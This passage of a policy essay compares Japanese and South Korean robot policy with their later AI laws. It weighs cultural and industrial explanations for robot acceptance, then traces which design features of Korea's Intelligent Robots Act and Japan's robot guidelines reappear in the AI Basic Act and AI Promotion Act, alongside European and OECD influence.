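| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |

American players exploited a trusting AI far more often than a trusting person, while Japanese players did so only a little more often. Japanese players who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

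This is the strongest evidence that Japanese people treat machines differently, but it is somewhat weaker than the paper's summary, which describes the exploitation of AI as "absent" in Japan. Among Japanese players who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a person. The study is too small to show whether that gap is real. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries was not statistically significant among players who expected their partner to cooperate.

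The experiment also does not show where the guilt comes from. The trust-game result held when Karpus and colleagues controlled for how religious people were, which counts against a religious explanation, although many Japanese people visit shrines without calling themselves religious. A person who feels guilty about cheating a robot may still want the government to inspect its manufacturer.

International polls show different attitudes to AI in the two countries. In KPMG's 2023 survey of 17 countries, fewer than a quarter of Japanese respondents were willing to trust AI, one of the lowest shares in the survey. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll of 25 countries, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share of any country, compared with half of Americans. If public opinion had determined the rules, Korea should have the more lenient AI law. But at the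 end of 2026, Korea had binding duties with fines, while Japan was still drafting its first penalties.

### The industrial explanation

According to a rival account, governments and companies first wanted a robot industry for economic reasons, then promoted the friendly robot and the idea of a robot-loving nation to help build it. Selma Šabanović argued in *Inventing Japan's "robotics culture"* (2014) that Japanese roboticists put this culture together by choosing traditions that suited their machines and presenting the machines as natural products of those traditions. MacDorman and colleagues similarly noticed in interviews that Japanese researchers commonly cited Shinto animism to explain why Japan accepts robots, but none admitted to believing in it personally.

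MacDorman and colleagues preferred institutional explanations for Japan's adoption of robots. Large Japanese companies retrained workers whose jobs were taken over by robots, while American firms more often dismissed them, so Japanese workers had less to fear from automation. Nearly two-thirds of Japanese bachelor's degrees were in science and engineering, compared with about one-third in the United States. The psychologist Sara Kiesler suggested to them that the process was self-reinforcing, because engineers whom Japan had trained to automate factories went on to create new markets for their skills. MacDorman and colleagues compared this to how American lawyers have created demand for their own services.

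The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson is more critical. According to Kureha's summary of *Robo sapiens japanicus*, she argues that the Japanese government promoted robots as familiar helpers while refusing to admit immigrants who could have done the same work. The city of Nanto entered Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, in a family register and listed its Japanese inventor as the father. Foreigners can't have their own register unless they become citizens, even if they have lived in Japan for decades. Robertson also found engineers building stereotypes about women into their robots. Some of them cut short conversations about women's work by calling the subject a Western way of thinking.

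The opening chapter of the 2015 strategy by the Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization offers much support for the industrial account. It justified a "robot revolution" by citing a working-age population that had fallen to 79 million, social security costs equal to 30% of national income, nearly 20 trillion yen of lost manufacturing output, and competition from Google and China, and it gave no religious reasons.

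*Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) describes what happened when the policy reached a care home near Tokyo, where James Wright spent months during a trial of three robots. Care workers gave up on Hug, a lifting machine, within days because wheeling it between rooms took time away from residents and it could lift only a few of them comfortably. Paro was more popular, but one resident wouldn't eat or go to bed without it and another kept trying to pull off its fur, so staff had to watch them. Pepper, a humanoid, led exercise sessions, but residents joined in only when a care worker stood beside it and copied its movements.

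The robots were meant to save labour but created more of it. If Japanese people had a deep readiness to live with robots, it should have shown in a care home with government-backed machines. Such readiness didn't make a heavy lift easier to push down a corridor, but the residents did respond to Paro, so perhaps it showed a little.

### What defenders of culture can reply

The two accounts are compatible. A ministry that promotes friendly robots will have more success with an audience that already likes them, and *Astro Boy* was popular long before any ministry had a strategy for service robots. Combining the accounts is reasonable, but it makes the influence of culture hard to test, since the same official brochure could be evidence for either one.

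Defenders can also say that the surveys measured the wrong thing. Many used the word "robots" without defining it, and some of the professors MacDorman surveyed were probably thinking of laboratory equipment. The money games avoid this problem and showed the largest difference.

Robertson's argument about immigration has also weakened. Japan has admitted foreign care workers in growing numbers, especially since it created a new visa for them and other workers in 2019, yet it continued to fund care robots.

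The industrial account explains the funding for robots better than it explains the choice of humanoids. A government worried only about labour would probably have started with cheap lifting aids and sensors, but Japanese laboratories preferred expensive humanoids. Comics and religion may well have influenced what engineers wanted to make and what ministries liked to fund. A competing explanation is that American robot research drew heavily on defence money, while Japan's post-war limits on its military left its engineers to look for civilian uses.

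### "Friend", family and "human-centric"

Beliefs about machines could still have entered the rules through the wording, and some official phrases do sound as if they had.

Korea's 2007 draft charter is the best example of a friendly attitude toward robots in the rules, since it called the robot a friend of humans and banned its abuse. But the same sentence that called the robot a friend also required it to obey. The Intelligent Robots Act of 2008 is less friendly still. According to Ju, Article 2 defines the charter as a code of conduct to prevent harms, "such as the destruction of social order", that could arise as robots become more intelligent. This definition strongly suggests that the government had some fear of robots.

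Concern for robots wasn't specifically Korean either. The Independent reported on the charter alongside a conference in Rome, where scientists planned to ask the European Commission for a robot ethics committee. The European Parliament later proposed making robots "electronic persons", and a Korean lawmaker then took up the idea.

Neither phrase changed the rules. The charter never took effect, so it gave Koreans no legal duty to treat robots as friends. By 2020 the government's AI ethics standards described AI as a tool, much as British researchers had in a set of robot principles for a national funding council. Korea adopted this view without apparent difficulty, although the philosopher David Gunkel had, according to Kureha, criticised it as Western and used Japan as the counterexample.

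Japanese officials preferred to show robots as part of family life. *Innovation 25*, which Shinzo Abe's first government published in 2007, describes a day in 2025 with the Inobes, a three-generation family that lives with a robot called Inobe-kun. Robertson reads this as nostalgia for a traditional household, with a machine taking over some of the housework. The story may have helped justify research spending, but it created no duties or permits. Paro's entry in the family register was also only symbolic and gave the robot seal no rights.

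The 2015 strategy is more practical. The Headquarters expected robots to free people from tedious tasks and improve nursing care, and predicted that this would bring about "a deeper appreciation for robots by each individual". The government also set a target for raising the share of people willing to have a robot help care for them, which would have been unnecessary if techno-animism were already widespread. Its phrase "robot barrier-free society" accompanied real changes to radio rules and a new test site, but the idea came from accessibility measures such as wheelchair ramps.

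The term "human-centric", from Japan's 2019 AI principles, means putting people above machines, which is nearly the opposite of techno-animism. Governments have used the term in very different kinds of rules. It appears in the first article of the European Union's AI Act, which has fines of up to 35 million euros, while in Japan it introduces advice that companies may ignore.

Kitano predicted that acceptance of robots would make rules for them easier to write, so a country at ease with robots might be expected to write those rules sooner. Pavement rules are a fair test because several countries had to regulate the same small delivery robots. The American state of Virginia allowed them on pavements in 2017, but Japan and Korea did not until 2023. The Japanese police justified their new rules by the results of trials.

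Kitano's account does fit one feature of Japan's robot policy, the near absence of ethics. Kitano worked on several government robot projects, rarely had occasion to discuss ethics in them, and took this as a healthy sign of trust in the machines. METI's 2007 guidelines dealt almost entirely with safety. Nearly twenty years later, Murakami (2025), in *&lt;Kijin Ba&gt;'s &lt;Rinri&gt; and Social Responsibility*, still finds no ethical code of conduct for robots in Japan and considers the country's future as a "robot superpower" in jeopardy without one. But Korea, supposedly just as comfortable with robots, announced an ethics charter before it had a robot law and tried again ten years later.

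## Which design choices carried over into the AI laws?

South Korea's AI Basic Act looks a lot like its Intelligent Robots Act. Both provide for a government plan that ministers must renew, a council for the ministries, many forms of help for companies, and an ethics code that the government may adopt but doesn't have to. Japan's AI Promotion Act resembles the New Robot Strategy in relying mostly on plans and advice. These similarities alone are weak evidence that officials reused their robot policy, because governments write most technology laws in much the same way.

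A feature shared by a robot law and a later AI law is good evidence of inheritance if something links the two laws, such as an agency that worked on both, a document that cites the earlier law, or unusual shared wording. It is also good evidence if comparable laws lack the feature, because the robot law is then the most likely source.

### Korea's two laws compared

| Feature | Robots Act | AI Basic Act | Change | Found in other Korean laws? |
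|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion as a stated aim | Robot industry and quality of life | AI competitiveness and quality of life, plus rights and dignity | Continued | Yes |
| Recurring basic plan | Every five years | Every three years | Changed | Yes |
| Coordinating council | None in 2008; one inside the industry ministry since 2011 | A committee under the president | Changed | Yes |
| Optional ethics code | Never adopted | Adopted in August 2026 | Continued | Rarely |
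| Certification | Voluntary mark until 2016; compulsory for outdoor robots since 2023 | Voluntary | Changed | Yes |
| Testing before regulation | Sandbox trials since 2019, under other laws | Government must support sandbox trials | Continued | Yes |
| Light penalties | Mainly for investment funds and theme parks | Fines of up to 30 million won for AI companies | Changed | Yes, but some laws are much harsher |
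| Insurance and liability | Compulsory insurance for outdoor robots since 2023 | None | Dropped | Yes, for cars |
| Risk categories and AI labels | None | Ten high-impact fields, notices and labels | New | Only in part |

According to *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a summary from Vietnam's Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, companies that provide high-impact AI must try to have it certified before launch. Public bodies must give preference to certified products, and the government can help small firms with the cost of certification. A delivery robot, by contrast, can't legally use the pavement without a certificate.

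The harshest penalty in the AI Basic Act, up to three years in prison, is for people who leak or misuse secrets they learned while carrying out duties under the Act. Similarly, the Robots Act's longest prison terms in 2008 were for misusing an investment fund.

Compulsory insurance is the most surprising omission from the AI Basic Act, since it is one of the most useful parts of the Robots Act, which lawmakers may have used as a model. Parliament made insurance compulsory for outdoor robots in 2023, and the requirement had been in force for thirteen months when lawmakers voted on the AI Basic Act. The omission is understandable, because an insurer can estimate how often a delivery robot will knock someone over much more easily than it can price every possible harm from AI. But parliament could have required insurance for just a few physical uses, such as medical devices.

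### The ordinary Korean technology law

Most of the other similarities can be explained by a common format for South Korean industry promotion laws. The first five articles of the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* and KLRI's *Information and Communications Technology Industry Promotion Act* (2009) cover the same subjects in the same order: purpose, definitions, the duties of national and local government, relation to other laws, and the basic plan, which the 2009 act calls a "promotion plan". Provisions on annual plans, statistics, technical standards, training, industrial complexes and a promotion agency follow. The industry ministry administered both laws.

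The 2009 act came a year after the Robots Act, so the robot provisions can't have come from it. Older laws are more likely sources. The article headings in KLRI's *Act on the Promotion of Nanotechnology*, a 2002 law, include a comprehensive plan, yearly implementation plans, surveys, specialist training, research complexes and tax relief. Korea's first general law on informatisation, from 1995, already had a basic plan and a committee under the prime minister.

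The nanotechnology act also has an article on assessing the technology's impact, as does the AI Basic Act, but the Robots Act doesn't.

The closest Korean relative of the AI Basic Act is probably the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization of 2020. The science ministry is responsible for both, and both require a plan every three years. The 2020 act covers technology that learns, reasons and makes judgements "by electronic means", and the AI Basic Act defines AI in almost the same words. The Robots Act instead defines a robot as a mechanical device that perceives, judges and moves.

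The AI Basic Act also cites the informatisation act by article number. According to the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, the government may fund research on using AI to implement Article 60 of that act, which covers safety measures, and research on emergency stops for AI products. Factory machines had emergency stops long before robot policy existed, so the idea may not have come from that policy. The AI Basic Act doesn't appear to cite the Robots Act.

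Jang complained in 2018 that Korean law on AI concentrated on developing and spreading the technology and had barely begun to deal with its social effects. The same could be said of the Robots Act and the nanotechnology act. Korean lawmakers seem to promote each new technology in roughly this way.

The main objection to this explanation is that the AI Basic Act also regulates. *통합적 접근의 명암* ("The Pros and Cons of an Integrated Approach", 2025), by Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar of the American think tank ITIF, calls it the world's first law to combine AI strategy, industrial promotion and regulation. The Robots Act has combined much the same things since 2023, but the dates don't fit very well with it being the source. A parliamentary subcommittee had agreed on an AI bill with both promotion and duties for high-risk AI in February 2023, three months before parliament added safety certification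 to the Robots Act.

### What came from Europe

The European Union is a much better source for the AI Basic Act's regulatory half. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with stricter rules for AI in a list of high-risk uses, and the final law passed in 2024. Nine of Korea's ten high-impact fields have at least a partial counterpart in it:

- Energy and drinking water fall under the EU's category of critical infrastructure.
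- Medical devices and vehicles are high-risk in many cases because EU product law already regulates them.
- Health care overlaps with the EU's rules on emergency triage and health insurance.
- Biometric analysis, hiring and loans, public services, and the assessment of pupils all have close equivalents.

Nuclear facilities are the exception. Korea also left out some European categories, including migration and the courts, and has no list of banned uses.

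The strongest evidence of borrowing is a small exception for art. In the EU, someone who publishes a deepfake as part of an evidently creative work can disclose it in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". Korea's AI Basic Act lets companies label artistic output in a way that doesn't hinder its exhibition or enjoyment. Two legislatures are unlikely to have chosen such similar wording independently, even if each decided on its own to accommodate artists.

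Korea's AI law defines an AI system as one that has varying levels of autonomy and adaptability and infers outputs, such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, that influence real or virtual environments. The EU's definition is almost the same. Both follow the OECD's, so Korea may have taken its definition from the OECD rather than the EU.

Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations* reports that a legal subcommittee reviewed the EU AI Act in April 2024, while the Korean bill was pending. When the bill passed, the government compared it with the EU law and President Biden's executive order on AI in its announcement. The 10²⁶ threshold for very large models seems to come from the executive order, since the EU uses 10²⁵. The term "high-impact" came from Canada.

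Korea's informatisation act, which took effect four months before the European Commission's proposal, provided for technical standards for AI that closely affects people's lives or physical safety. The concern about dangerous uses therefore came partly from Korea, but the list of uses and the labelling rules came mostly from Europe.

Korea didn't copy Europe's penalties. Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won. Europe's maximum for breaking the duties on high-risk AI or labelling is 15 million euros, nearly 900 times as much. For a large company, it is 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Seungmin Helen Lee compares the Korean maximum with Europe's 35 million euros, which is about 2,000 times as much, but this overstates the difference a little because the largest European fines are for banned uses.

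Small fines are common in Korean technology law, but Korea's privacy law allows penalties of up to 3% of a company's turnover. Parliament chose not to follow that model in the AI law.

### The best case for inheritance

The ethics code is the design choice most likely to have come from robot policy. Under Article 18 of the Robots Act, the government may enact a charter and must then take steps to spread it. Article 27 of the AI Basic Act similarly lets the government adopt ethics principles, and if it does, the science minister must publicise them and write a plan to put them into practice.

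This combination of an optional code and compulsory publicity is unusual. Neither the nanotechnology act nor the 2009 act on the information industry has an article on an ethics code. Korea's informatisation law already covered ethical behaviour online, so the Robots Act wasn't the first technology law to mention ethics, but a national code for the people who make and use one technology is much rarer.

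The robot charter also has an indirect link to the AI law. The National Information Society Agency reportedly built its 2018 ethics guidelines on the charter, and the Software Policy & Research Institute had studied why it failed. Some of the people writing AI ethics for the Korean government therefore knew the robot project well, but it is unclear how much they contributed to Article 27.

The government used the new power on 21 August 2026, when ministries jointly published *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* ("AI Ethics Principles of the Republic of Korea"). It lists three values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles (human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusion, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency). The principles have no legal force, but ministries are supposed to base their ethics guidelines for particular fields on them.

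An appendix gives separate roles to suppliers, users, and government and society. The 2007 draft charter also had chapters for makers, users and government. The charter's chapter on the robot's duties and its instruction to treat robots as friends have no equivalent.

The new principles partly restore a user duty that the government left out of its 2020 standards. Under the 2007 draft, users were not to modify robots illegally. Under the new principles, they should not bypass or disable a system's safety and security features. This rule is better than the original because it specifies which modifications to avoid. A woman who installed unofficial software on her father's care robot would be ignoring the principles if the software removed the robot's speed limit, but not if it only changed the robot's voice.

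However, the wording mostly suggests foreign influence. The ministries addressed the principles to "AI actors" and printed the English term beside the Korean one. The OECD used that term in its 2019 principles to mean people and organisations with an active role in the life cycle of an AI system. The seven principles don't mention robots or the old charter. The appendix covers self-driving cars and industrial machinery, but only as examples of AI that could injure someone.

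Yuseon Heo, Yeonhui Lee and Jiwon Shim found that scholars generally treat robot ethics as the first stage of AI ethics (*인공지능 윤리와 로봇 윤리, 차이와 연속성*, "AI Ethics and Robot Ethics: Difference and Continuity," 2020). The two subjects merged in work from 2016 to 2018, as robots became autonomous systems. AI ethics therefore probably inherited some ideas from robot ethics. This is weaker evidence that the AI statute drew on the Robots Act, because lawmakers could have read the same philosophers without consulting that Act.

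No committee report, explanatory note or ministerial statement seems to name the Robots Act as a model for the AI Basic Act. That doesn't rule out influence, because parliament merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and their drafters didn't have to list everything they had read. The limited evidence suggests that officials deliberately kept the two laws apart. Parliamentary staff had objected when a lawmaker tried to bring AI software under the Robots Act, and a different ministry then took charge of AI. The Robots Act remains in force, and KLRI's 2025 list of its contents still includes the five-year plan and the policy council.

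### Japan's robot and AI policies compared

Japan had no robot statute to copy, so the comparison is between its robot guidelines and strategy and its AI law.

| Feature | Robot policy to 2015 | AI Promotion Act and guidelines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion as a stated aim | Yes | Yes | Continued |
| Recurring basic plan | One five-year strategy, with no legal duty to renew it | A legal duty; two plans by July 2026 | Changed |
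| Coordinating council | An initiative of companies, universities and institutes | A headquarters of cabinet ministers | Changed |
| Optional ethics code | None; the guidelines covered safety | Voluntary principles since 2019; the Act requires guidelines | New |
| Certification | Voluntary, under ISO 13482 | None in the Act | Dropped |
| Testing before regulation | Special zones and a national test field | No special scheme in the Act | Dropped |
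| Light penalties | No fines for ignoring the guidelines | No fines yet | Continued |
| Insurance and liability | Government still considering the question | Government still considering the question | Continued |
| Learning from accidents | Makers log injuries and serious faults | Government can analyse cases of harm and give advice | Changed |

"Dropped" means only that the AI law doesn't include these features. Companies can still certify care robots under ISO 13482 or test drones in Fukushima, and Japan has had a general regulatory sandbox since 2018.

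The Act's institutions follow a common Japanese pattern. The Basic Space Act of 2008 created a headquarters chaired by the prime minister, with the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for space policy as deputies and every other minister as a member. It also requires the government to write a basic plan for space. The AI Strategic Headquarters of 2025 has the same structure, with a minister for AI in place of the minister for space policy, and the government must write a basic plan for AI. Japan set up similar headquarters for information technology in 2001 and intellectual property in 2003. Officials designing an AI headquarters therefore had several complete models to choose from, none of which concerned robots.

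Even the mild duties on the public are fairly standard. Under the AI Promotion Act, citizens should try to learn about AI, just as they should try to eat healthily under the food-education act. The AI law is slightly firmer than usual with businesses, which must cooperate with government measures. Under the Basic Act on Cybersecurity of 2014, they should try to cooperate.

The power to analyse cases of harm can also be explained without robot policy, since learning from accidents wasn't unique to it. In 2006, METI's robot study group wanted a centre to collect accident reports. But since May 2007, manufacturers and importers of consumer products in general have had to report serious accidents to the government.

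Japan's robot and AI guidelines are linked through its economy ministry, METI, which wrote the 2007 robot safety guidelines, led the case against a general AI law in 2021 and co-wrote the current AI guidelines for business. Each time, METI asked companies to assess their own risks and keep records, without fining those that refused. This continuity is stronger evidence of carryover than anything linking the two Korean statutes. METI's robot guidelines also put safety measures in the same order as the communications ministry's 2017 AI draft, but this is weaker evidence because that order is standard in machine safety.

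Still, METI's experts didn't argue in 2021 that soft law had worked for robots. Japanese ministries had been steering industries through unofficial advice for decades before household robots existed, so METI's use of soft law for AI probably came from that habit rather than from its experience with robots.

Europe had much less influence on the Japanese Act, which has no high-risk categories and no compulsory labels. The bill that the government outlined in November 2026 is closer to foreign rules, since it would put binding duties on developers of the most capable AI. But its drafters seem to be responding mainly to the new AI models rather than to those rules.

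### Influence outside the two countries

In 2007, the drafters of Korea's charter were looking abroad for ideas. TechCentral.ie reported that European researchers were about to publish a roadmap for robot ethics in Rome. Shim Hak-bong of the industry ministry presented the Korean project at a robotics conference that year, so foreign specialists heard about it early.

Ten years later, the European Parliament mentioned South Korea and Japan in its robot resolution, mainly because it was worried about competition. Members wrote the attached charter with help from their own research service, and chose to begin with civil liability, which both Asian governments kept postponing. Korean or Japanese rules are hard to find in the resulting text.

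UNESCO's science-ethics commission, COMEST, paid more attention to the robot documents but knew little about them. Its September 2017 report (in Latvian, *COMEST ziņojums par robotikas ētiku*) describes both the Korean charter and METI's guidelines. The commission relied on a 2008 publication and wrote that it was unclear whether either document was finished, although METI had finished its guidelines ten years before the report. The commission also repeated a proposal that robots should report to a central database any injuries they caused, whereas the final guidelines had makers keep the records.

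UNESCO's recommendations don't seem to owe much to either country. One is to introduce new robots cautiously, in small, well-monitored settings, and to study how they affect people. For this, UNESCO's commission cited the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who treats new technology as a social experiment, so the resemblance to Fukuoka's robot zone is probably a coincidence.

Japan has had more influence through AI diplomacy, from the Takamatsu principles to the Hiroshima code. It also funded early work on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* thanks the government for this support, though the funding doesn't show that Japan wrote the text. No G7 text appears to cite the 2007 robot guidelines.

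The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024. Its structure closely follows Singapore's model framework, with no obvious influence from Korean or Japanese robot policy. Vietnam's justice ministry published a long summary of Korea's AI law in October 2025, two months before Vietnam's parliament passed its own AI law. Vietnamese officials had therefore read the Korean law and may have borrowed from it, but the summary doesn't prove that they did.

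Only the technical work on robots clearly changed a rule abroad. A manufacturer in Germany or Italy can use ISO 13482, a standard that Japanese engineers helped write, to show that a care robot meets European safety law. Korean officials used a similar test for Mobin's delivery robot.
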